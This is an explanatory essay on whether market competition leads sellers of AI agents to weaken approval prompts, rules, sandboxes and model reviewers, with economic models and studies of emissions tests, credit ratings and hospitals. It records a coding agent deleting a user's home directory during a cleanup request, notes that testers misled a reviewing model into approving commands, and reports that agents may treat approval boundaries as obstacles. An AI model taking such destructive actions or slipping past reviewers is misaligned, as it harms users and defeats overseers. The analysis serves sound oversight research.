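# Does competition remove the checks that stand between an AI agent's decision and its action?

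## What is an action gate, and what does it cost?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, plans a series of steps towards a user's goal and carries them out through other software. It may edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments. There is no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the usual features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, called a "tool call", which the program around it executes.

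An action gate is a check that an action must pass before a system carries it out, whether a person, a rule, a device or a model does the checking. Gates are much older than AI agents. In stock markets, a pre-trade check is an automated test of an order's size, price or credit limit before the order reaches an exchange. In factories, an interlock is a device that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, while a guard is open or a condition is unsafe. Every gate creates friction, meaning the time, attention and business that those who work with it lose. Firms compete on speed and convenience, so they have a reason to reduce friction. The question here is whether they do so by weakening the gate.

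### One command, four gates

In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to clean up packages in an old code repository, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series from a company that sells tools for isolating software. The agent ran a command that Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, put on record:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

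`rm` deletes files. The letter `r` makes it delete folders and everything inside them, and `f` turns off its confirmation prompts. The first three names are folders that could plausibly need tidying. The last two characters stand for the user's home directory, so the command wiped most of the user's Mac.

The simplest gate is a confirmation prompt, a request for a person to approve one proposed action before it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A user shown the same command in this mode would have to notice two characters at the end of a line. Few people would approve it if the prompt spelled out "this also deletes your home directory", so clear wording helps. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and describes a coding agent from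 the Chinese company Tencent that adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands.

A fixed rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. It compares the proposed action with a list and returns the same result every time. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order: rules that deny come first, then rules that allow, and a person decides whatever is left. A rule against deleting home directories would have stopped this command. Fixed rules are also fast. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision for a rule-based gate that his own company develops.

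A rule only guards against a danger that somebody foresaw and wrote down. The rule that protects the home directory would let the agent delete `tests/` even if that folder held the only copy of a month's work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that whether an agent can safely delete all temporary files depends on how the user works, which can't be determined from the command's pattern. People also write very broad allow rules, which let a named kind of action run without review each time. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of internal users of the company's coding agent, Codex, had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost any program.

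A sandbox is an enclosure that limits which files and networks an agent can touch. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex manual, distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must ask before crossing it. By default, Codex may edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there without a prompt. The operating system would block a sandboxed command from deleting the user's photographs and mail, but not from deleting `tests/`. If the repository were under the home directory, the command could still empty it. A sandbox therefore acts as a gate only when an action would cross its boundary. Uchibeke classes sandboxing separately from checks on individual actions because it contains damage without judging the actions taken inside.

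A model reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one that checks for mass deletion, data theft and malicious code before a tool call runs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* leaves the sandbox unchanged but has a reviewing agent, rather than a person, approve or block actions at its boundary. Unlike a rule, the reviewer has access to the user's request, so it can detect that a command erasing a home directory doesn't match a request to "clean up packages". In Anthropic's version, the program also checks whether the repository contains unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer.

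The working agent already knows the request, but Trębacz and colleagues use a second model to review its actions. They argue that training pushes the working agent to finish its task, so it tends to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower job. It can still be wrong, and their testers misled it into approving commands, so they do not expect this kind of gate ever to provide the guarantees of a fixed rule.

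Products combine these gates. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users limit an agent's reach, 15 included approval while the agent ran, and 14 included written rules.

### Tests and monitoring

IMDA treats testing before release and monitoring after the fact as separate steps. Testing can estimate how often an agent writes a stray `~/` over many trial tasks, but not whether the command now on the screen contains one. Monitoring examines the record of what an agent has already done. In the case that Willison recorded, Claude went through the user's log and correctly identified the characters that had caused the deletion, but the files were already gone.

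Checking an action afterwards is reasonable when someone can undo it. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit project files freely, for users who would rather review the changes together afterwards, and a bad edit to a file with a saved history is easy to reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from allied countries, recommends human approval before actions where an error would do serious harm, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. The two kinds of check can overlap, because a monitor that pauses an agent halfway through a task becomes a gate for everything the agent does next.

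### Hard stops, warnings and defaults

A hard stop blocks an action and the user cannot override it on the spot, while a dismissible warning lets the user decide whether to proceed. Claude Code has used both for practically the same act, deleting the home directory. In September 2026, if an agent in Manual mode tried to do this with `rm`, the program showed a prompt and the user could allow the command with one keystroke. If the agent used `Remove-Item`, the equivalent in Microsoft's PowerShell, the program blocked the command in every mode without asking.

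Hard stops are rarely absolute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the reviewing model should never approve, but a user who insists can leave that mode or run the command by hand. This takes more effort than dismissing a warning. Warnings can also become less effective over time because of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many prompts in a row. A hard stop keeps working until somebody decides to remove or bypass it, and that decision can be identified later.

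Designers also have to choose what happens when a gate breaks down. Uchibeke's system denies every action if it cannot reach the service that makes the decisions. IMDA likewise recommends refusing actions when the human supervisor cannot be reached. Allowing actions during a failure keeps the work moving, but the gate no longer checks them.

Much of this is configurable, so a product's list of settings is a poor guide to how much checking happens. Claude Code has six permission modes, including a bypass mode that lets an agent act without an approval step. A few checks still apply in that mode. Deny rules still block actions, and the `rm` prompt still appears unless the user turns it off, an option described in the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The mode in which a session starts matters most, because users stay in it unless they know another exists and make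 the effort to switch. Sellers have changed these starting modes, as Anthropic did in August 2026.

Users can override defaults. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode in mid-2026, when Manual was still the default, so many people were choosing to avoid prompts. An employer can remove that option. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a company-wide configuration that gives staff only the two sandboxed modes.

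### What the prompts cost

A gate's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. A false alarm is a stop or warning over a harmless action.

In a hypothetical case, an agent carries out 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The gate prompts for approval on 1,000 actions, including all 10 dangerous ones, so 990 of the prompts, or 99%, are unnecessary. If each prompt takes five seconds, they take about 83 minutes in total, and all but 50 seconds of that is spent on harmless actions.

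The high share of unnecessary prompts mostly reflects how rare dangerous actions are, rather than a badly made gate. With 9,990 harmless actions, a gate that stopped only one in a hundred of them would still raise about 100 false alarms for every 10 real ones. To bring unnecessary prompts down to half of the total, it could stop only one harmless action in a thousand.

Now narrow the gate so that it prompts on 100 actions, and suppose that one of the dangerous ones slips out of its scope.

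| | Wide gate | Narrow gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 10 | 9 |
| Unnecessary prompts | 990 (99%) | 91 (91%) |
| Time at five seconds each | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Dangerous actions that run with no prompt | 0 | 1 |

The narrow gate saves 75 minutes but lets one dangerous action through. The wide gate is worth the extra time if that action would take an afternoon to repair, but not if it would take ten minutes. If the action would erase a company's customer records, the wide gate is easily worth the 75 minutes.

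That comparison assumes that the person refuses every dangerous action that triggers a prompt, but in a trial that Anthropic ran in 2026, people approved most of them. The catch rate of a confirmation prompt depends on the person as well as the software. Suppose that after hundreds of harmless prompts, the user of the wide gate refuses only 5 of the 10 dangerous actions, while the user of the narrow gate, who is less fatigued, refuses 8 of 9. The narrow gate then takes a tenth of the time and stops more dangerous actions. Whether removing prompts makes a product less safe therefore depends on which prompts are removed and whether anyone was still reading them.

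Trębacz and colleagues report real figures to compare with these numbers, in what they call an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. At five seconds each, those approvals would have taken an hour. The model reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. The snapshot is good evidence about friction, but it doesn't establish the catch rate, because it doesn't count the dangerous actions among the 713 approved or the 9,280 unreviewed.

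The five-second assumption is also low, because it covers reading and clicking but not the time an agent sits idle while its user is away. Trębacz and colleagues report that approval requirements often make long background sessions impossible. Gates that don't need a person also add time. At Uchibeke's 53 milliseconds per action, checking all 10,000 actions by rule would take about nine minutes of machine time, and a model reviewer adds a delay and a computing cost to each action it reviews.

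The person who spends time or money on a gate may not be the one harmed when it misses a danger. The user spends the minutes, or the user's employer pays for them in wages. The seller may pay for the reviewer, as Anthropic has done for subscribers on several of its plans since August 2026, and it loses business if customers find the prompts tiresome. The first time someone opens an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Anthropic's program shows a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. The case of the wiped Mac is the easy one, because the user who wanted a tidy repository also lost the files and could weigh the minutes against the loss. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an imaginary organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems to reduce friction; an attacker gets in through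 a minor tool and has the agent approve payments. The staff who no longer had to approve things may never bear that loss, and neither may the company that sold them the agent. What happens to the gate when one person spends the minutes and another bears the loss?

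## Why might competition weaken a gate, and when should it not?

A simple inequality shows what can go wrong when one person pays for a gate and another bears the loss. Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous, k the gate's catch rate, L the loss if a dangerous action runs, and c the cost of the gate per action. On average the gate prevents a loss of pkL per action, so society gains from it if

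pkL > c

The gate's owner, meaning whoever controls it, may bear only a share s of the loss. The owner gains from the gate only if

spkL > c

Suppose an agent's actions are dangerous once in 10,000 times, with a loss of $50,000 each time. (All the dollar figures for gates in this section are invented.) A gate catches 80% of the dangerous actions and costs $1.50 per action, which is a minute and a half of somebody's time at $60 an hour. It prevents an average loss of $4 per action, so society is $2.50 better off per action with it. But an owner who bears a quarter of the loss gains only $1 from the gate and pays $1.50, so the owner drops it. Even a perfect gate would be worth only $1.25 to this owner, so improving the gate wouldn't change the decision.

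Now suppose the catch rate is 10%, perhaps because people approve the prompts without reading them. The gate is worth 50 cents to society and still costs $1.50, so removing it is sound. An outside observer would need to know the catch rate to distinguish this removal from the harmful one. Repairing the gate may be better still. If a redesign brought the catch rate back to 80% at the same running cost, society would again be $2.50 per action better off than with no gate, but an owner who bears a quarter of the loss has no reason to pay for the redesign.

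Nothing so far involves a competitor. A monopolist who bore a quarter of the loss would drop the gate too. The claim that competition removes useful gates needs further premises:

1. The gate prevents more loss than it costs.
2. Some buyers dislike the friction enough to switch to a seller without the gate, and they outnumber those who would switch the other way for the protection.
3. The business that a seller wins by dropping the gate, plus the cost it saves, exceeds its own share of the extra losses.
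4. No law or agreement holds every seller to the same gate.

If all four are true, sellers will drop gates they would have kept without rivals, or will at least have another reason to drop gates they were already removing.

### Two sellers

Suppose two firms sell competing agents and each bears half the losses its own agent causes. The gate is now worth $2 per action to its seller and costs $1.50, so a seller with no rival would keep it. But customers find the prompts annoying, and if only one seller drops its gate, it takes business worth $1 per action from the other. The table shows each seller's gain or loss per action, compared with both keeping the gate.

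| | B keeps its gate | B drops its gate |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its gate** | A: $0, B: $0 | A: −$1.00, B: +$0.50 |
| **A drops its gate** | A: +$0.50, B: −$1.00 | A: −$0.50, B: −$0.50 |

Whatever B does, A is 50 cents better off without its gate. B is in the same position, so both drop their gates and end up 50 cents per action worse off than before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The sellers' customers and other people lose a further $2 per action, which is their half of the losses that the gate prevented.

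Competition has raised the seller's cost for the gate from $1.50 to $2.50 without making the gate any slower. The extra dollar goes to the rival, so the seller loses it but society does not. The harm competition adds is that the seller counts a lost customer as a cost of safety, even though losing the customer uses up no time or computing.

With these numbers, competition decides the outcome only when a seller bears between 37.5% and 62.5% of the loss. Below that range, a seller drops the gate even without a rival, and above it, a seller keeps the gate even if its rival doesn't. Within the range, both sellers would profit from a rule requiring them both to keep the gate, and they might well ask for one. Sellers below 37.5% would oppose it. An industry's reaction to a proposed rule is therefore some evidence of whether the problem is competition or sellers that bear too little of the loss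 to keep the gate even without a rival.

The game also assumes that each seller chooses once. In practice, sellers of agents can see a rival's new default settings the day they change and copy them soon afterwards. A seller that expects its rival to follow within a week would attract extra customers for only that week, and may decide that changing first isn't worth it. But if customers rarely switch back, a week's lead could be worth a lot.

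### A race with one prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

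Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e multiplied by the safety level. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is

µ/(en)

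With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. But if µ is at least as large as e times the number of teams, no team gains by cutting safety, so they all choose the maximum. Halving the enmity, e, or doubling µ would be enough for two teams to choose maximum safety, even though they would still be rivals.

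Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. By their formulas, the two teams' 50% chance of disaster rises to about 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. When everything is public, the leading team's safety level falls as its lead shrinks.

In this model, the size of the prize drives safety down, rather than the chance to pass losses on to other people, because a team that causes a disaster suffers it in full. The model probably exaggerates the pressure on sellers of agent products, since they compete for shares of a market and a seller that keeps its prompts doesn't lose every customer. Its condition for full safety, a high µ, is still useful. It means that capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners adds little. If buyers choose a coding agent mainly for the quality of its code, a seller gains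 little by removing prompts. But if the leading agents write equally good code, prompts may be one of the few differences that a buyer notices.

### Drift without a rival

Other researchers have explained the loss of safeguards with little or no reference to a market. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of work on industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In his model, daily work moves within a space bounded by economic failure, an unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to reduce their effort, and both pressures push the work towards the limit of safety. People try small variations in how they do a job and keep the ones that save trouble, until an ordinary slip is enough to cause an accident.

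The pressure towards less effort exists without competition. A user who is tired of approving commands will look for the setting that stops the prompts, even if only one agent is on sale. Rasmussen thought that competition increased the pressure on costs, and he blamed "an aggressive, competitive environment" for the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. But the Soviet state ran Chernobyl, which had no market rivals, so production pressure inside an organisation must be able to have a similar effect.

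Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge explains why nobody notices the drift. Separate departments and companies made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to save time or money on its own task. None could see how much of the safety margin the others had used. He argued that backup protections make this worse, because breaking one has no visible effect while the others hold.

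The same thing can happen with gates. Suppose that an agent's actions would cause an average loss of $5 each if unchecked, and that they pass through two independent gates, each of which costs $1.50 per action and catches 80% of dangerous actions. Together the gates catch 96%. With one in place, the other prevents only another 80 cents of loss per action, so removing it is sensible. But if each gate's manager reasons this way and assumes the other gate will stay, both gates are removed. The company then saves $3 per action but loses another $4.80, even though each manager calculated correctly from the information available and no competitor was involved.

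In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Vaughan (2004) describes how an organisation can keep operating a gate that no longer stops anything. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. A presidential commission concluded that managers at the US space agency, NASA, had broken rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan initially held the same view, but abandoned it when she found that three supposed violations had all complied with NASA's rules.

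One of the gates was a "launch constraint", a status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. NASA placed one on the boosters in 1985 after a flight badly damaged the seals. The project manager then waived it before each remaining flight that year, without fixing the seals. The commission concluded from the waivers that he had ignored the constraint, but Vaughan found that each waiver was a signed document that followed an extra engineering review. The gate worked as its designers had intended, though it stopped none of those flights.

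Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found damage to the seals after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight then became a precedent for accepting more damage. She gives three causes: people gradually came to share a belief that the seals were safe through this process, the working culture took compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted, and the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was. By the time a risk assessment reached the top level of review, a thick package of charts had been cut to two pages and a ten-minute presentation.

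NASA wasn't seeking profits, but it did compete for a share of the federal budget, and Vaughan traces much of the schedule pressure to budget cuts. Her explanation therefore depends on scarce resources, but not on a market. We can't tell from one case how far the same beliefs would have drifted at a well-funded agency. The case also illustrates how costs can direct attention. A booster manager told Vaughan that parachute problems took up far more of the working day than the seals, because a booster sank if its parachute failed and was expensive to replace. Eroded seals had no serious economic consequences until the accident.

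Each action that turns out well lowers the owner's estimate of p in the inequality, but it should lower it only slightly. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a user who switches off the prompts has a 90% chance of getting through the next 1,000 actions without trouble. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is still 37%. A month without trouble is weak evidence that the gate was unnecessary, though it may feel conclusive to the user. A seller that can see millions of actions can estimate p much more accurately if it examines them.

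### When users are right to ignore a warning

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, defends people who ignore security advice. He argues that advice does more harm than good unless the effort of following it is smaller than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm from an attack. This is nearly the same test as pkL > c, applied to the whole population of users.

Much of the security advice of the time would have taken users more time than it saved them. Herley estimated that 0.37% of users a year fell for phishing, in which a fake website collects passwords, and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting things out. The average user therefore lost about 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times what it would save even if it prevented every attack. Browser warnings about a site's security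 certificate did worse. Herley could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms.

That is a strong argument against counting every ignored warning as a loss of safety, and it doesn't depend on competition. It has two weaknesses when applied to gates. Herley observes that criminals avoided certificates because they didn't want to trigger the warning, and he accepts that browsers couldn't just do without certificates. A gate can likewise deter attackers and so have nothing to catch, and its record of catches then understates its value. A gate might deter an attacker from planting malicious instructions for an agent, but it won't deter an agent from deleting the wrong folder by accident.

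The other weakness is that Herley gives users two different reasons to refuse security advice. Some advice took more effort than it was worth, whoever bore the loss. But he also notes that US banks covered nearly all the money stolen from customers' accounts, so users had little to gain from being careful. This second reason is a low value of s. It makes refusing rational for the user but not necessarily good for everyone. A user who lets an agent act unchecked on an employer's database may be in the same position.

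### Why a seller might keep its gates

Herley's banks are also part of the case against the competitive argument, because they feared for their reputations as well as bearing the direct losses. PayPal's head of information security complained that phishing was damaging the company's brand. Losing customers after an accident has the same effect on a seller as paying part of the damages. In the two-seller game, if lost customers raised the seller's share of the loss from 50% to 70%, the seller would keep the gate whatever its rival did.

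If a seller were liable for all the damage, it would keep its gate, because the gate prevents $4 of loss and costs $2.50 under competition. This works only if the seller can pay. A firm with $10,000 in assets can pay at most a fifth of a $50,000 loss, even if the law holds it liable for the full amount.

Buyers may also pay for safety. If a customer bears half of the loss, the gate is worth $2 per action to them, which is more than the $1.50 it costs. The seller could keep the gate, charge for it and still win the customer. Competition would then favour the better gate. But this incentive covers only the losses that buyers expect to bear. A customer's colleagues and clients may also bear losses, and they can't switch the customer to a safer agent.

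*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy where AI makes work cheap but checking it stays expensive. In the model, a firm can safely automate a task only if checking the result costs less than its "verification budget", the most it will pay for safety. Checking costs more when the checker's wage is high or when mistakes take a long time to appear, and less when the checker has more experience. Mistakes can appear within milliseconds in programming but take years in investing. So gates should last longest on actions that a person can judge quickly, and other gates should become harder to justify as agents take on longer tasks.

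In their model, a firm's verification budget depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for, through lawsuits, insurance or damage to its reputation. As that amount approaches zero, the budget collapses and firms run agents unchecked. Each firm's checking also produces tools and knowledge that help other firms, so each has another reason to leave the checking to others. But if firms do have to pay for harm, Catalini and colleagues expect them to compete on their ability to guarantee results, and customers to pay extra for work with proof of how it was done.

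They also warn that sellers may try to avoid the cost of checking by having one AI check another. This reduces c, but if both AIs make the same mistakes, the true catch rate will be lower than it appears. The model is theoretical, and they only sketch several of these extensions and don't test it on data. In the model, competition can support or undermine gates, depending on whether sellers pay for failures and whether buyers can tell a well-checked product from a badly checked one.

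Buyers probably can't compare agents' gates very well at the moment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents to see which safeguards an outsider could identify. The tools an agent could use were clear in 40 of them, but the points at which a person or a policy could stop it were clear in only 6. Only 4 made clear whether the agent's work was checked by something independent of it. Most of the documents were research papers rather than product manuals, so the count doesn't measure what a careful customer could learn about a particular product. But Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and even there gates were hard to compare. Customers do, however, notice the friction a gate causes within minutes. Shi and DiFranzo add that people buy agents so that they can stop watching, which makes an interruption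 more annoying than in an ordinary program.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true at once, and several predict that gates will disappear. They differ on which gates would disappear first and what would restore them.

| Explanation | Does it need rival sellers? | Which gates go first | What brings them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between sellers | Yes | Those that rivals do without, even if they work | A common rule for all sellers |
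| Losses that fall on other people | No | Those that mainly protect outsiders | Liability, even for a single firm |
| Fatigue and least effort (Rasmussen) | No | Those that interrupt most often | Fewer interruptions, or constant pressure for safety |
| Normalised deviance (Vaughan) | No, but scarcity helps | Those with a long run of apparently harmless exceptions | An accident, or a review by outsiders |
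| Rational refusal (Herley) | No | Those that prevent least harm per minute of effort | A better catch rate or less effort |

Competition and fatigue are the explanations whose predictions differ most. If competition causes the removal of gates, a seller should remove a gate soon after a rival does, but keep similar gates in products that face no rival. Gates should return, and stay, once a rule covers every seller. The US securities regulator cited this kind of competitive pressure when it imposed a common rule on brokers' order checks. If fatigue is the cause, people should switch off gates even in a monopoly or inside a single firm, and users should often do so before the seller does. A common rule would then bring back the prompts, but people would approve them without reading or find a way around them.

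The timing of a gate's removal is not enough to show whether competition caused it. A seller may copy a rival's removal because the rival's experience showed that the gate was useless, which is closer to learning than to competitive pressure. Users can also tire of the prompts and stop reading them, so that the catch rate falls and a rival later wins customers by removing a gate that had already stopped working. In that case competition hasn't destroyed any protection, though it may have removed the incentive to repair the gate. It helps to know the catch rate before the removal, and to compare owners who have many rivals with owners who have few, as statistical studies of rivalry and leniency do.

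## Has competition been shown to loosen checks?

Competition has loosened checks in some markets. The most detailed evidence comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages run the tests under licence. If a car fails, its owner has to repair it, qualify for a one-year exemption, or get rid of it. Most of the garages also repair cars, and one that fails a regular customer's car risks losing repair work worth far more than the test fee, which the state sets at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

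### Garages with rivals nearby

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests by 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year. The average facility had 1.6 rivals, and 93% of cars passed.

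Each extra rival was associated with a 0.089 percentage point rise in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so that rise is equivalent to about one in 80 failures becoming a pass. The rise was roughly three times the average for the first rival, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

Crowded areas differ from empty ones in many ways, so most of the paper tests other explanations. Police departments, universities and utilities run 442 of the facilities for their own vehicles, so these facilities don't compete for customers. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of neighbours, though they might have if mechanics were simply learning tricks from each other.

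The next test used a known method of cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the engine. A car from 2000 or earlier can be tested with two unfinished indicators, and a newer car with only one, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. Nearby rivals had a clear effect on the pass rates of older cars and almost none on those of newer cars.

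Garages also seem to have been lenient towards the customers they were most likely to lose. Owners of luxury cars switch garages less often, and rivals had no detectable effect on those cars' pass rates. New garages, most of which closed within two years, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones did. Where there were no rivals, new garages were about one percentage point stricter than established ones.

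All this is consistent with garages fearing that they'll lose customers, but Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. They also inferred leniency from pass rates and didn't retest any cars.

They estimate that if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure, which is about 2% of the nearly two million failures over the four years. They also cite earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and drivers will travel more than two blocks to find a lenient garage. Still, the number of close rivals may leave a lot of the leniency unexplained.

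The seller of an AI agent may be more like a company that designs a product than a garage that inspects one. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. It acts as a check because many pension funds and other investors are allowed to hold only bonds that an agency rates as "investment grade". The company issuing the bond usually pays for the rating that investors rely on. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but Fitch's share of the ratings in a typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

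Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study the two older agencies' ratings between 1995 and 2006. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The figure was one in nine with further controls for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics, and about one in 17 for individual bonds.

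Higher ratings could have been more accurate, so Becker and Milbourn also checked how well ratings predicted default. Firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms where Fitch had 13% of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31%. The check was still in place, but it was worse at separating risky borrowers from safe ones where Fitch had the larger share.

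Fitch's growth was not clearly related to an industry's borrowing or profitability. Defaults were no harder to predict from company accounts where Fitch was strong. The effect on ratings was larger for heavily indebted firms, which have more reason to want a good rating.

However, the comparison of defaults rests on fewer than 200 cases, and Fitch didn't enter industries at random. Researchers dispute whether its growth caused the change. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the link, controlling for Fitch's non-random entry, and weighed the view that agencies feel pressure to please issuers against the view that they won't sacrifice their reputations. Evidence on government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share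 but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

Becker and Milbourn argue that a rating agency stays honest to protect its future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so a good reputation is worth less. Defaults are rare and may come many years after the rating, so investors have little chance to punish a careless agency in the meantime. This explanation differs from the two-seller game, in which a seller drops its gate for fear of losing customers now.

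### Hospitals before and after fixed prices

Hospital care is a useful contrast, though it isn't a check, because patients want good care, while the owner of a dirty car wants a lenient test. England's National Health Service tried two kinds of competition.

From 1991, public hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, who bargained over price. Buyers had little information about quality, and the government didn't publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, compared about 200 hospitals on deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack. The average death rate between 1995 and 1998 was 19%. Death rates were slightly higher at hospitals with more competitors within a 30-minute drive, relative to the local population. Moving from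 the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition added about 0.9 percentage points. The version published in 2004 also describes the effect as small.

The study's main weakness is that it compares different hospitals over a single period. Hospitals with many competitors tend to be in cities, where patients are often poorer and sicker. Propper and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and for local unemployment, but had no records of individual patients. When they looked at deaths by neighbourhood instead of by hospital, the pattern reversed in roughly the most competitive fifth of areas. They called their results preliminary.

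In 2006 the government set fixed prices for almost all hospital treatment, required family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and began publishing more about quality. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) compared 2003 with 2007 to see whether care improved more where patients had more hospitals to choose from. They measured choice with a concentration index, which is high when a few hospitals treat most of an area's patients.

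A hospital with a 10% lower index had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% lower after the reform, which would take the average rate from 13.2% to about 12.9%. Spending didn't rise. Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates before the reform and lower ones afterwards. The same calculation for 2001 and 2003, both before the reform, showed no such change. Gaynor and colleagues report that Cooper and colleagues, in a 2010 version of a separate study of these reforms, also found that competition reduced heart-attack deaths.

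But the reform applied to every hospital at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Prices, choice, information and managers' freedom also changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. Heart-attack patients go to the nearest hospital, so hospitals weren't competing for them directly, and the argument holds only if their death rate reflects general quality. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on waiting times or on rates of one hospital infection. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, reviewed the evidence from both periods and questioned whether it supported the government's proposals.

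Economists also often cite Rose (1990), which related airlines' profits to their accident rates, as evidence that financial pressure reduces safety. But profits are a poor measure of competition, because an airline can lose money when fuel is expensive or its managers are bad, even on routes where it has no competitor. A link between low profits and accidents would therefore fit Rasmussen's account of cost pressure at least as well as it would fit an explanation based on competition.

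### Why the results differ

| Study | What the paying customer wants | What the customer can see | Price | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues, emissions tests | A pass | The result, at once | Fixed by the state | More passes |
| Becker and Milbourn, credit ratings | A high rating | The rating, at once | Set by the agencies | Higher, less accurate ratings |
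| Propper and colleagues, hospitals in the 1990s | Good care at a low price | Price, but little about quality | Negotiated | Slightly more deaths |
| Gaynor and colleagues, hospitals after 2006 | Good care | Some measures of quality | Fixed by the state | Fewer deaths |

Fixed prices help explain why the hospital results changed. If the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, a hospital earns money from each patient it attracts. It can't attract them by charging less, so it has to offer better care. But when buyers can easily compare prices and can hardly judge quality, a hospital may win more contracts by cutting both.

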